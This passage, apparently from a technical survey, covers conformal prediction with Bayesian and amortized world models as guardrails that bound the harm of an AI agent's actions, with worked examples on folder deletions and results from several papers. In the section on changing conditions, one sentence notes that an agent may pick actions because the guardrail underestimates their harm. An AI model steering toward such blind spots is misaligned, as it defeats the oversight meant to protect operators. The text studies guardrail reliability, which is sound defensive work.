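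Mixing real and simulated outcomes reduces the error but does not eliminate it. With equal numbers of each, the threshold is about 2.6 hours and real coverage is 81%. Real coverage falls short of the target by the simulated share of the calibration set multiplied by the difference between simulated and real coverage at that threshold.

The company can correct the simulator for actions that ran by comparing its predictions with what happened. It can't do this for blocked actions, and the simulator may be badly wrong about databases even if it is accurate about log folders. If the world model has no hypothesis about encryption keys, none of its simulated deletions will destroy one.

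The company can instead run a blocked command on a copy of the server, so that a real machine produces the outcome. It would still need evidence that the copy and the live server respond the same way, and it can get that only from commands that have run on both.

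## Conformal Bayes for general models, 2021 to 2026

Full conformal prediction needs a new posterior for every candidate outcome, and early versions of conformal Bayes could compute it quickly only for conjugate models. For most other models, users run Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws a large sample of parameter values from the posterior. Even a 20-second run is too slow to repeat for every candidate and every new case. Fong and Holmes showed how to handle all the candidates and cases with a single run.

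### Reweighting the posterior sample

Suppose MCMC has drawn T parameter values θ₁, …, θ_T from the posterior, given n recorded cases. Apart from rescaling, adding one more case multiplies the posterior probability of each value by the likelihood of that case. The old sample can therefore represent the new posterior if each value gets the weight

w_t = f(y | x*, θ_t) / [f(y | x*, θ₁) + … + f(y | x*, θ_T)],

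where x* stands for the inputs of the new case, y is the candidate outcome, and f is the likelihood. Fong and Holmes call this add-one-in importance sampling. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Run MCMC once on the n recorded cases.
2. Choose a grid of candidate outcomes for the new case.
3. For each candidate y, compute the weights.
4. Compute the posterior predictive density of every case i, including the new one with outcome y, as the sum of w_t × f(y_i | x_i, θ_t) over the sample. A low density means a strange outcome.
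5. Find the share of the n + 1 cases whose density is no higher than the new case's. Keep y if this share exceeds α.

For example, suppose a world model describes repair times by a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and the sample contains three values for the mean: 1, 1.5 and 2 hours. The candidate, a repair of 4 hours, has likelihoods of 0.004, 0.018 and 0.054 under these values, so their weights are 6%, 23% and 71%. With these weights, the candidate has a density of 0.043, compared with 0.36 for a past repair of 1.5 hours. It stays in a 90% prediction set if more than a tenth of all cases, including the candidate, have a density of 0.043 or less.

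Step 4 uses each old case's own inputs, whereas Deliu and Liseo's printed procedure uses the new case's inputs for every score. Following the printed version would compare the repair time of an old log folder with the prediction for a new database. It would also treat the new case differently from the others, so the rank argument would no longer apply.

With T samples, n training cases and g candidates, each new case takes T × (n + g) likelihood evaluations and then roughly g × T × n multiplications. In a test on 442 diabetes patients, Fong and Holmes used 8,000 samples, 309 training cases and 100 candidates. MCMC took about 22 seconds, and the conformal intervals for all 133 test patients took another 0.7 seconds. Rerunning MCMC for every patient and candidate would have taken more than three days.

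Reweighting works poorly when a candidate moves the posterior far from the original sample, because a few values then get nearly all the weight. In the three-value example, the effective sample size is only about 1.8. With 8,000 samples, the effective size in the diabetes test stayed large enough for the candidates that mattered. The coverage guarantee holds only up to simulation error and grid spacing, which changed coverage by at most 0.8 percentage points in these experiments. The weights are also correct only if the sample comes from the exact posterior, so variational and neural approximations need a further correction.

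Conformal Bayes has an advantage over ordinary regression methods in tuning. Many methods have a setting that controls how strongly they shrink estimates towards zero. If an analyst chooses this setting from the n old cases and then runs full conformal prediction, the new case has no influence on the choice, which breaks the symmetry that the proof needs. A Bayesian model can put a prior on the setting, and the weights then update it along with the other parameters.

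### A simpler version with split data

Deliu and Liseo describe a split version, which computes the posterior only once and needs no weights. The simplest score is the distance between the outcome and the posterior predictive mean, which gives every interval the same width. Scoring by how far the outcome falls outside the model's own interval lets the width vary with the model's uncertainty. The predictive density can also serve as the score, but the resulting set may consist of several pieces, and finding them requires searching over candidate outcomes.

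In simulations with 20 observations, Deliu and Liseo found that the full version gave the best balance of coverage and width, while the split versions were more variable. Splitting has little downside for a world model already trained on a much larger dataset, because the company can then use all its own records for calibration.

### Two kinds of bad prior

In the diabetes test, Fong and Holmes used linear regression on ten measurements to predict how far the disease had progressed. They scaled the outcome to a standard deviation of 1, set an 80% target, and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the patients.

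| Prior | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Noise much too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |
| Effects much too close to zero | 77.9% | 2.56 | 80.9% | 2.60 |

Conformal Bayes completely repaired the damage from the bad noise prior. Conformal prediction uses only the ranking of the cases, and a wrong noise level hardly changes that ranking because, with constant normal noise, an outcome's density depends almost entirely on its distance from the prediction.

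The other bad prior pulled the effects of all ten measurements towards zero. Without the measurements, an 80% normal interval would have been 2.56 wide, so this model had learnt practically nothing from them. The Bayesian interval still had nearly the right coverage because the model's estimate of the noise rose to compensate. Calibration kept the coverage on target but could not recover the information lost because of the prior.

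Calibration can also make intervals narrower. On 506 records of Boston house prices, again with an 80% target, a model with a reasonable prior covered 86.0% of prices at a width of 1.35. The errors had heavier tails than the model assumed, which probably made its intervals too wide. Conformal Bayes covered 80.0% at a width of 1.12.

### Coverage within groups

A company may have records of several kinds of action, with only a few of each. Fong and Holmes handle such data with a hierarchical model, in which each group, here a kind of action, has its own parameters and a shared prior pulls them towards one another. The method fits one model to all the data but calibrates each group separately, so coverage holds for each group and cases need to be exchangeable only within their own group.

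They tested this on five simulated groups of ten cases each. The model assumed that all groups had the same noise level, but the true standard deviations ranged from 0.28 to 2.30. The target coverage was 80%.

| Group | True noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian width | Conformal coverage | Conformal width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 2.30 | 52% | 3.61 | 81% | 7.27 |
| Group 4 | 0.28 | 100% | 3.57 | 84% | 1.23 |
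| All five | 0.28 to 2.30 | 83% | 3.61 | 81% | 3.65 |

The Bayesian intervals' overall coverage looked correct, although they missed almost half of the outcomes in group 2. The conformal intervals had nearly the same average width but were twice as wide as the Bayesian ones in group 2 and about a third as wide in group 4. In a second simulation, where the noise really was the same in every group, both methods had the right coverage, but the conformal intervals were 13% wider because each group was calibrated on only ten cases.

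Each group still needs enough cases, as with any separate calibration. Fong and Holmes also analyzed radon measurements from 919 homes in 85 Minnesota counties, and about half of the counties had four measurements or fewer. In a county with four measurements, any error rate below 20% gives an infinite interval.

### Empty prediction sets

In classification, a conformal prediction set can be empty. Fong and Holmes predicted whether each of 569 breast tumours was malignant or benign, with an 80% coverage target. The Bayesian set was the smallest one with at least 80% posterior predictive probability. It contained the right label for 99.0% of the test tumours and had 1.06 labels on average. The conformal set contained the right label for 81.2% and had 0.81 labels on average, because 18.6% of the sets were empty.

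The model was too accurate for an 80% target. It gave most of the recorded tumours' true labels a probability close to 1. If it gives a new tumour a 0.9 probability of being benign, that may still be lower than the probability it gives the true label in four fifths of the recorded cases. "Benign" is then excluded from the set, as is "malignant", with its probability of 0.1, so the set is empty. Empty sets mostly appear when the allowed error rate is higher than the model's own.

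An empty set is always wrong, because every tumour has one of the two labels. It indicates that the model's prediction is less certain for this case than for most of the recorded ones. Fong and Holmes suggest reporting the model's probability instead.

A guardrail should allow an action only if its prediction set contains just "no harm". If it instead allows every action whose set excludes "harm", it also allows actions with empty sets, even though the model is unusually uncertain about them. Empty sets already count as errors under the coverage guarantee, so blocking these actions can only reduce the harm that the agent causes.

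Models with similar coverage can also make very different errors. On 195 voice recordings of people with and without Parkinson's disease, conformal Bayes had 81.5% coverage, and 7.0% of its sets were empty. About 11.5% of all sets contained only the wrong diagnosis, compared with 0.2% for the tumour model, which had almost the same coverage. A guardrail that blocks when the set is empty would therefore be much safer with the tumour model.

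### The smallest sets for a given coverage

Any score that treats the cases alike gives valid coverage, so the reason to use the posterior predictive density must be that it gives smaller sets. Hoff (2021), in *Bayes-optimal prediction with frequentist coverage control*, proved that, under mild technical conditions, it gives the smallest sets on average if the prior is right, among all methods with the same coverage under every distribution. The average is the expected set size over possible distributions, weighted by their prior probability. The theorem covers independent draws of an outcome, without inputs such as folder size.

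The proof builds on the rank argument. If we have ten repair times, nine old and one new, but don't know which is new, each is equally likely to be the new one under any distribution. So for almost every collection of ten, a method with exactly 90% coverage under every distribution must accept nine of them as possible new values and reject one.

Accepting a value makes some prediction set larger, namely the one that the method produces when the other nine values are the data. The prior gives the probability of those data. To keep the average size low, the method should reject the value for which the other nine are most probable. For each value,

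p(all ten) = p(other nine) × p(value | other nine),

and the left side is the same whichever value we pick. The value to reject is therefore the one with the lowest posterior predictive density given the other nine.

The leave-one-out version scores each case using a model fitted without that case, whereas the add-one-in version includes it. Both give the same sets for a normal model with a conjugate prior, but Deliu and Liseo show that the two versions' scores can rank cases differently for binomial data. The leave-one-out version can also reuse one MCMC sample, but it needs separate weights for each case. Computing these weights involves dividing by the case's likelihood, which makes them unstable when that likelihood is small.

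Hoff also showed that no conformal method with a higher constant coverage can have smaller sets on average. It remains open whether a method could do better if its coverage varied between distributions but never fell below the target.

A good prior may make the intervals only slightly narrower. Hoff calculated the reduction for a related method that assumes normal noise, in a regression with 75 inputs and 100 cases. When the true effects were small and the prior reflected this, the intervals were about 10% narrower than the standard ones. The reduction shrank as the effects grew, and if the effects were typically twice as large as the prior implied, the intervals could be wider than the standard ones.

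### Limiting the cost of a bad prior

A wrong prior can widen prediction intervals much more than a right one narrows them. *Robust Bayes-Assisted Conformal Prediction* (Ashouritaklimi, Cortinovis and Caron, 2026) considers a predictor trained on one population and applied to another, so its errors may no longer average zero. The calibration cases come from the same population as the new cases, so coverage still holds and only the interval width is affected.

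They put a Bayesian model on the predictor's errors alone, which avoids the need for priors on thousands of network weights. The prior says that the errors average zero. A score that trusts this completely is the distance of an error r from zero. A score that ignores it is the distance of r from the mean r̄ of the other n errors. Trusting the prior is better when it is right and there are few cases, because the mean of ten errors is a noisy estimate. One of the two robust scores that they propose chooses between these extremes automatically. It is the distance of r from a × r̄, where

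a = max(0, 1 − s²/(n r̄²))

and s² is the variance of the other errors. With ten errors and a variance of 1, a mean error of 0.2 hours gives a = 0, so the score trusts the prior. A mean error of 3 hours gives a = 0.99, so the score almost ignores it. The other robust score uses a heavy-tailed prior for the mean error and changes more gradually.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues tested the scores on a predictor that estimates age from photographs and was trained only on people aged 18 to 50. The table gives the average interval width with ten calibration cases and a 90% target.

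| Score | Faces aged 18 to 50 | Faces over 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the prior completely | 3.39 | 7.86 |
| Conjugate prior with a fixed weight | 3.45 | 5.02 |
| Ignores the prior | 3.63 | 2.92 |
| Robust, with the formula for a | 3.50 | 2.90 |
| Robust, with the heavy-tailed prior | 3.44 | 2.86 |

Compared with trusting the prior, the robust scores reduced the width by almost two thirds for the older faces and increased it by only 1% to 3% for the younger faces. But the score that ignores the prior was nearly as good. Its width was about 5% greater than the heavy-tailed version's for the younger faces, and this difference nearly disappeared with 50 calibration cases.

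A guardrail benefits less from recentring than these widths suggest, because it needs only the upper end of the interval. Suppose the errors in predicted repair time have a standard deviation of 1 hour, and there are many records. If the world model predicts 3 hours too little on average, the 90% interval computed by trusting the prior ends 4.3 hours above the prediction, while the recentred one ends 4.6 hours above it. Recentring narrows the interval only by removing low values, which the guardrail doesn't need to exclude.

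If the model's predictions are instead 3 hours too high, recentring moves the upper end from 4.3 hours above the prediction to 1.4 hours below it, so the guardrail can allow many more harmless deletions. However, the score from the first server example, actual minus predicted hours, does at least as well in both cases and needs no prior for the errors. Its limit is 4.3 hours above the prediction in the first case and 1.7 hours below it in the second.

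### When several models compete

A company may have several world models and no clear reason to prefer one. It can't simply use whichever gives the smallest set for the new case, because that choice would invalidate the guarantee. Bhagwat, Jiang and Kong (2025), in *CBMA*, average the models' predictive densities instead. The title stands for conformal Bayesian model averaging. For a candidate outcome y, the weight of model k is proportional to

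p(model k | data) × p_k(y | x*, data),

where p_k is that model's posterior predictive density. The second factor updates each model's probability as if y had really occurred. The weighted average is then the posterior predictive density of one larger Bayesian model that includes all the others as hypotheses, so the usual coverage guarantee applies. Once the individual models have their posterior samples, the averaging itself takes a fraction of a second.

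If one of the models is true, its weight approaches 1 as data accumulate, and the expected size of the sets approaches the size that model would give alone. If none is true, the weight goes to the model closest to the true distribution in relative entropy.

The gains over the best single model were small. In a simulation with 60 training cases and an 80% target, the averaged intervals were 0.535 wide, compared with 0.534 for the true model and 0.547 and 0.577 for two wrong ones. In another simulation with 60 training cases, where all eleven models were only approximations, averaging gave a width of 2.63, compared with 2.67 to 2.71 for conformal intervals from individual models. Bayesian model averaging without calibration gave a width of 3.12 and covered the outcome more often than intended. The method therefore mainly protects against picking a bad model.

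Another approach calibrates each model separately and keeps the outcomes that a majority of the prediction sets include. On samples of 50 to 150 California housing records, Bhagwat and colleagues found that this gave intervals 8% to 15% wider than their own method did. The guarantee is also weaker, since a majority vote over sets that each have 90% coverage ensures only 80% coverage.

A model with higher posterior probability can give larger conformal sets. Suppose true repair times vary around each folder's average with a standard deviation of 1 hour, and the folders' averages also have a standard deviation of 1 hour. Model A uses the correct average for every folder but sets the noise level to 0.5 hours. Model B leaves out the differences between folders but has the right overall spread. B's relative entropy from the truth is 0.35 and A's is 0.81, so after 100 records the odds in favour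 of B are typically about e^46 to 1. But the 90% conformal intervals are 4.7 hours wide with B and 3.3 with A, because calibration corrects for A's wrong noise level but not for B's missing information about folders. Estimating A's noise level from the data would solve the problem.

### Judging a model when coverage is guaranteed

In conformal Bayes, calibration controls the error rate, while the model determines how informative the prediction sets are. Engineers therefore need to compare world models by the size of their calibrated sets, or by how many harmless actions the guardrail blocks, rather than by coverage. In the diabetes test, coverage was 81% under all three priors, but the width of the sets ranged from 1.87 to 2.60.

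Fong and Holmes suggest computing the Bayesian interval as well, because a large difference from the conformal one is a sign of misspecification. This check would have detected the bad noise prior, where the interval widths were 1.14 and 1.87, but not the prior that made the model ignore all ten measurements, where they were 2.56 and 2.60.

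## Approximate and amortized posteriors inside a conformal wrapper, 2021 to 2026

A guardrail that has to answer within seconds cannot run MCMC for every query. Developers can instead use amortized inference, which trains a neural network to output an approximate posterior in one pass. The approximation differs from the exact posterior by an unknown amount. Whether a conformal guarantee still holds despite this error depends on whether the wrapper is split or full, and on whether anyone ever observes the quantity it predicts.

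### A frozen network in a split wrapper

Split conformal prediction remains valid under any approximation error, because its proof requires only that the score be a fixed function of each case. A network frozen after training provides such a function, however far its output is from the exact posterior.

The network's output can be random. Suppose it estimates each repair time by averaging over 20 sampled explanations. The sampling adds noise to the scores, but they stay exchangeable as long as every case gets its own fresh sample of 20. If the company instead used 2,000 samples per case for calibration and 20 in live operation, the live scores would be noisier than the calibration scores, and coverage could fall.

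### What a poor approximation costs

Suppose a live service reads 5% of the folders that an agent proposes to delete, and a flag in the description marks those folders. Repairs take 9 hours on average for flagged folders and 1 hour for the rest, with a standard deviation of 1 hour in both cases. An exact posterior predictive would use the flag, but the amortized network had few flagged examples in training, so it ignores the flag and predicts 1 hour for every folder. The score is actual minus predicted hours, and calibration data are plentiful.

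| Target and model | Ordinary folders: upper limit and coverage | Flagged folders: upper limit and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, exact posterior | 2.3 hours, 90% | 10.3 hours, 90% |
| 90%, network | 2.6 hours, 94.7% | 2.6 hours, 0% |
| 98%, exact posterior | 3.1 hours, 98% | 11.1 hours, 98% |
| 98%, network | 9.3 hours, almost 100% | 9.3 hours, 60% |

At the 90% setting, the network's total coverage is on target, since 0.95 × 0.947 is 0.90. But a guardrail that allows deletions whose upper limit is eight hours or less lets through every flagged one, and 84% of those do harm. At the 98% setting, the wrapper can't reach its target while missing all the flagged cases, so the threshold rises until it covers most of them, and the guardrail then blocks everything. With the exact posterior, the guardrail would allow the ordinary deletions and block the flagged ones at both settings.

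Since calibration cannot repair such a prediction, Moslemi, Liang and Shahbaba (2026), in *SCOPE Before You Sample*, try to focus computation where it affects the prediction set. Their method runs MCMC only along the few parameter directions that move the set's boundary. For the rest, it uses variational inference, which fits a simple distribution, here a normal one, to the posterior. On six real datasets, the median computing time was 89 seconds, compared with 1,171 seconds for MCMC over all parameters.

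In one simulation, the outcomes could form two separate clusters. The calibrated sets from SCOPE differed from the ideal set by a total length of 0.83 on average, and those from full MCMC by 0.81. The figure was 3.01 for a conformal method that can only output a single interval and so has to include the gap between the clusters. All three had close to 90% coverage.

### Full conformal Bayes and broken symmetry

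Full conformal Bayes tolerates less approximation error, because its scores must treat the new case exactly like the old ones. The exact posterior meets this requirement because it multiplies the prior by one likelihood for each of the n + 1 cases, and the order doesn't matter. The add-one-in method, however, draws parameters using only the old cases and then accounts for the new case by weighting the draws. This gives the same scores with enough draws from the exact posterior, but may not if the draws are too few or come from the wrong distribution.

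Suppose a model estimates a separate average repair time for each of 20 kinds of deletion, using five records of each kind, a flat prior and a known noise level of 1 hour. Suppose also that its variational approximation is so narrow that all the draws practically equal the averages of the old records. The difference between an old repair time and the average for its kind has a variance of only 0.8, because that repair time helped to determine the average. For a new repair time, the variance is 1.2. The new repair time therefore tends to be further from the average than the old ones, and a 90% prediction set covers it only about 82% of the time. Under the exact posterior, the average would shift towards each candidate outcome, which would bring coverage back to about 90%.

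The usual diagnostic is the effective sample size, which drops when a few draws get nearly all the weight. In Fong and Holmes's diabetes test, it fell faster under the prior that made the noise much too small. Such a model's own intervals are too narrow, so the edges of the conformal set lie far in its tails, where few draws fit the candidate well.

A low effective sample size is a warning, but a high one is little reassurance, because it measures only how evenly the weight is spread. In the example with 20 kinds of deletion, all the draws are the same, so the weights are equal and the effective sample size is at its maximum, even though coverage is 82%. *Simulation-based Calibration of Uncertainty Intervals under Approximate Bayesian Estimation* (2024) lists both exchangeability and valid draws from the model's posterior as key assumptions of conformal Bayes.

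Fong and Holmes suggest correcting the weights for the difference between the variational and exact posteriors, but did not test this. Such a correction cannot help where the approximation produces no draws.

Conformal prediction can remain valid under random sampling if the sampling preserves the symmetry. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* describes a weighted conformal method that samples some orderings of the data instead of summing over all of them, and adds the actual ordering to the sample. Its coverage guarantee is exact even with one sampled ordering. However, this method approximates the weighting step, not the posterior. For an approximate posterior, the simpler remedy is to freeze it and use split conformal prediction on records that were not used to produce it.

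### When the calibration set is no longer fresh

Moslemi and colleagues state that the split conformal guarantee requires the fitted model not to depend on the calibration cases, and those cases to be exchangeable with the new case given everything that went into the model. Ordinary development practice can easily violate this condition.

A large network's pretraining data may include the company's old incident reports. If the network has memorised a share c of the calibration records, it predicts their outcomes almost perfectly, so their scores are close to zero and lower the threshold. With a 90% target and many records, coverage for new cases is then (0.9 − c)/(1 − c), which is 86% if c is 30%, 80% if it is 50%, and 50% if it is 80%. Calibrating only on events that happened after the training data were collected avoids this. Similar events in the training data don't cause this problem,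 provided they give the network no more information about the calibration cases than about the new one.

In the split algorithm that Deliu and Liseo print, the training step draws parameters from the posterior given all n cases, including those reserved for calibration. The argument requires the posterior given only the training cases. Anyone who followed the printed version would bring back the asymmetry from the example with 20 kinds of deletion.

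Repeated tuning has a similar effect. Suppose engineers calibrate 20 equally good networks with unrelated errors on the same 99 records, and keep the one with the lowest threshold. Each network alone would have 90% coverage on average, but the selected one has only about 84%, because its low threshold is partly due to chance. With 1,000 records, its coverage is about 88%. The loss is smaller if the networks make similar errors. Recalibrating the selected network on fresh records restores the guarantee.

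SCOPE's default version reuses one set of data to choose the parameter directions, select between two fits and set the threshold. In tests on eight benchmarks with a 90% target, its coverage ranged from 89.7% to 91.8%, compared with 89.3% to 91.1% when it used a fresh calibration set, so the reuse had little effect on coverage. The theorem for the default version subtracts a penalty from the guaranteed coverage that depends on how many different prediction sets the method could have produced. The penalty vanishes as data accumulate, but Moslemi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting bound can be vacuous at the sample sizes they studied.

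An update to the model also invalidates the old threshold. Suppose the score is the error divided by the model's predicted standard deviation, and an update halves all the predicted standard deviations without making the predictions more accurate. Every score doubles, and coverage at the old 90% threshold drops to 59%. The company can get a new threshold without collecting new outcomes by rerunning the old records through the new model, unless the updated model was trained on those records. Changes to the prompt or to the documents the model retrieves also require rerunning the records, because they change the scores.

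### Posteriors over hidden quantities

So far, the wrapper has predicted an outcome that someone eventually observes, but scientists often want a posterior over something they never observe directly, such as the masses of two colliding black holes. In simulation-based inference, they write a simulator that turns parameters into data. They draw many parameter values from the prior, simulate data for each, and train a network to estimate the posterior from the data.

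Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, tested how often such posteriors contain the true parameters. They used seven problems, including epidemics, particle collisions and gravitational waves, with 1,024 to 131,072 simulations for each. For the amortized methods, they trained five networks per setting and checked the credible regions on at least 5,000 new simulated cases. The other methods approximate one posterior at a time, so the team repeated the inference for each of 300 datasets.

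Every method was overconfident on at least one problem: its regions contained the true parameters less often than stated. Overconfidence was worse with few simulations and sometimes persisted with many. Averaging five networks raised coverage, though sometimes not enough. Hermans and colleagues argue that overconfidence is a more serious error in science than underconfidence, because it can rule out the truth, while a region that is too large only fails to rule out false values. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) repeats this position and calls perfect posterior approximations unfeasible. But average coverage alone is a weak test, because a network that ignores the data and always returns the prior passes it perfectly.

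Conformal prediction can correct the average coverage of an approximate posterior. In *Variational Inference with Coverage Guarantees in Simulation-Based Inference*, Patel, McNamara and colleagues (2023) simulate extra pairs of parameters and data for calibration. The score is one divided by the network's approximate posterior density at the true parameters. Simulating a pair often takes little compute, so the calibration set can be as large as needed.

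They tested this on a time-series model with two parameters and a galaxy model with eleven, training networks for each with three objectives. The first two, ELBO and IWBO, tend to produce posteriors that concentrate on part of the true one. The third, FAVI, rewards high density at the parameters that generated each simulated dataset. The table shows coverage before and after calibration at a 95% target, with the estimated size of the calibrated regions.

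| Objective | Time series: before, after | Area | Galaxies: before, after | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 4.0%, 95.0% | 1.32 | 68.2%, 95.0% | infinite |
| IWBO | 40.7%, 95.5% | 1.42 | 92.5%, 95.1% | 1.4 billion |
| FAVI | 92.6%, 94.9% | 0.75 | 95.3%, 94.6% | 5.4 million |

Calibration corrected the coverage even of a network whose 95% regions contained the truth only 4% of the time, but its calibrated regions were much larger than FAVI's. For the galaxies, the ELBO network gave some true parameters a density so low that the computer rounded it to zero, and the calibrated region then included the whole parameter space. Patel and colleagues also choose among networks by the size of their regions. They then draw a second calibration set, because the first no longer guarantees coverage once it has been used to choose.

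### Coverage for one observation

Cabezas, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *CP4SBI*, propose two ways to make the region more reliable for the particular measurements a scientist has. LoCart fits a regression tree that groups observations with similar scores, and calibrates within each group. CDF computes the share of the network's posterior draws that have a lower score than the true parameter, and calibrates that share, so the threshold for the original score varies with the observation.

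Cabezas and colleagues tested both methods on ten benchmarks with a 90% coverage target, using 8,000 simulations for training and 2,000 for calibration. With posteriors from normalizing flows, a type of neural density model, both methods came closer to 90% coverage for individual observations than the alternatives on eight of the ten benchmarks. A single global threshold did better on a predator-prey model. LoCart required at least 300 cases in each group, so 2,000 calibration cases allow at most six groups. The theory requires separate data for building the tree and setting the thresholds, but the researchers used the same cases for both and reported little effect on average coverage.

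For the CDF method, they also bound how much a bad posterior can reduce coverage for one observation. Apart from errors due to limited calibration data and posterior draws, the loss is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy between the approximate posterior and the exact one. If both are normal with the same spread, and the approximation's centre is off by a fifth of a standard deviation, D is 0.02 and coverage could fall by up to 10 percentage points. If the centre is off by a full standard deviation, coverage could fall by up to 50 points. Computing D for a real network requires knowing the exact posterior.

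### How misspecification returns

When the calibration pairs come from a simulator, the guarantee holds on average over parameters drawn from the prior and data drawn from the simulator, as Cabezas and colleagues state. Calibration corrects for errors in the network, but not for errors in the prior or the simulator.

Suppose θ measures how heavily other systems depend on a folder. The prior for θ is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The access log gives a reading equal to θ plus noise, which the simulator assumes is normal with standard deviation 1. The posterior is centred on half the reading, and the calibrated 90% region extends 1.16 on either side of that centre.

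| Situation | Actual coverage |
|---|---|
| Prior and simulator both correct | 90% |
| Noise really has a standard deviation of 2 | 70% |
| θ really averages 3 instead of 0 | 32% |
| Prior and simulator correct, but only folders with θ = 3 | 25% |

In the last case, nothing is misspecified. Folders with such a high θ are so rare under the prior that they barely affect the average, even though they may be the most dangerous to delete.

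More simulated pairs would not change any of these figures. Hermans and colleagues assumed a correct simulator throughout, and Patel and colleagues left misspecified simulators to future work. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) calibrates on draws from the posterior, so its regions describe where another draw from that posterior would fall. If the posterior is wrong, those regions can miss the truth almost every time.

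### Statements that nobody checks

Scientist AI, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, combines both kinds of prediction. A neural network approximates the Bayesian posterior over true-or-false statements in ordinary language. It can answer a query in a single pass or average over latent statements that a second learned component, the Explainer, proposes. For the folder, one such statement might be "a live service depends on these files".

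If the query is about hours of repair work, a split wrapper can calibrate the final answer no matter how crude the approximation is or how few latent statements the Explainer samples. The company would have to keep the calibration outcomes out of the training data, so the posterior could not use that evidence. Each further round of training would require a new threshold.

The latent statements are harder to calibrate because often nobody finds out whether they were true. If the model generated the missing labels, calibration would only test whether the model agrees with itself. The company could calibrate on the statements that staff eventually checked, but staff probably investigate mostly after something has gone wrong, so those statements may not resemble the rest. It also can't simply use what people wrote at the time as labels. Bengio and colleagues separate the fact that someone made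 a claim from the claim's truth, and calibrating against an engineer's note that "nothing uses this folder" would measure how well the model predicts engineers' notes.

A bound on repair time does not need labels for the latent statements, since calibrating the final answer corrects for their errors on average. But the system can also show users these statements as an explanation, such as a 3% probability that a live service depends on the files, and the wrapper's guarantee does not cover that probability. The bound itself has the same problem when the harm is hard to detect, such as a corrupted backup that nobody tries to restore.

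## Coverage when conditions change or the agent adapts, 2021 to 2026

A deployed guardrail can lose exchangeability in several ways, even if its records were representative on the first day. The world may change, as when the company moves its backups to a slower provider. The agent's actions also change later cases. For example, once it has deleted the stale folders, most of those left are in use. The agent may also choose an action because the guardrail underestimates its harm, which concentrates the guardrail's errors in the actions that run. Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a shift only if someone can work out the weights, which is usually not possible here.

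### How much coverage drift can cost

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give a bound on the coverage lost to an unknown shift. Each record i gets a fixed weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the new case gets weight 1. If the cases are independent, coverage is at least

1 − α − 2 × (w₁d₁ + … + w_n d_n) / (1 + w₁ + … + w_n),

where d_i is the total variation distance between the distribution of record i and that of the new case. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. It is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they do not overlap. For dependent cases, the bound replaces 2d_i with the distance between the whole sequence and the same sequence with record i and the new case swapped. Setting all weights to 1 gives ordinary conformal prediction, so the bound applies to that as well.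 If the cases are exchangeable after all, fixed weights cost no coverage.

Suppose each record has 0.99 times the weight of the next more recent one. If the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 per case, coverage falls by at most 2 percentage points. After a sudden change, coverage falls by at most 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases recorded since the change. This bound is 37 percentage points after 100 cases and 5 after 300.

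The bound is much less useful for rare harm because the coverage loss is additive, so a loss of 2 percentage points turns a limit of 0.1% into one of 2.1%. Giving old records less weight also limits how low the error rate can go. With a decay factor of 0.99 per record, the new case has at least 1% of the total weight, so any target below 1% gives an infinite threshold. A 0.1% target needs a factor of about 0.999 or more, and the loss is then guaranteed to stay below 0.1 percentage points only if the distribution shifts by less than about one part in two million per case.

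Nobody observes the distances d_i, so the company has to know something about the shift in advance. Barber and colleagues think qualitative knowledge is often enough, such as knowing that drift is gradual, which makes recent records more relevant. They also show that only changes in the scores matter. If folders grow larger but the world model predicts large folders just as well as small ones, coverage does not suffer. A world model can therefore preserve coverage by accounting for whatever is changing.

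The test used 3,444 observations of electricity transfers between two Australian states, with a 90% coverage target. One version of the method also gives recent data more weight when fitting the model. This breaks the symmetry that full conformal prediction needs, so it first swaps the time labels of the new case and a randomly drawn record.

| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full conformal prediction | 85.2% | 0.565 |
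| Weighted calibration | 89.0% | 0.606 |
| Weighted calibration and weighted model | 89.3% | 0.527 |

When they shuffled the same data, which makes them exchangeable, all three methods had coverage between 89.9% and 90.8%.

### Adjusting the error level after every outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, need no knowledge of the shift, but they do need to see each outcome. Their method uses an error level α_t that changes from round to round:

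α_{t+1} = α_t + γ × (α − err_t).

α is the target, γ is the step size, and err_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the prediction set and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each error lowers the next level by 0.95 percentage points, which makes the next set larger, while each success raises the level by 0.05 points.

For any sequence of data whatever, the average error rate over T rounds differs from α by at most

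(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (Tγ).

With γ = 0.01, an initial level of 0.05 and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 0.96/10, so the average can be off by up to 9.6 percentage points. After 10,000 rounds, it can be off by up to about 1 point.

Most of that room is for too few errors, however. Adding up the updates shows that the number of errors above target is (α₁ − α_{T+1})/γ. The level cannot fall below −γ, because a negative level makes the set include every outcome, so the next outcome cannot be an error and the level rises. In the example, there can be at most (0.05 + 0.01)/0.01 = 6 errors above target. With a 5% target, that means at most 56 errors in 1,000 rounds instead of 50.

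Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock volatility, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005. They refitted a standard volatility model on the previous 1,250 trading days and measured coverage over two-year windows. They show four of the twelve stocks they examined, chosen because a fixed error level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive method's coverage varied no more than it would with independent errors at a 10% rate.

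Prediction sets can have the correct average coverage and still be very uneven. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a close relative of the method that adjusts the threshold directly. With a constant step size, its coverage for the next case keeps swinging between values near 0 and near 1, even when the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Shrinking the steps stops the swings if the distribution of the scores stabilizes, but makes the method slower to react to a later change.

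### Why an average does not prevent one irreversible loss

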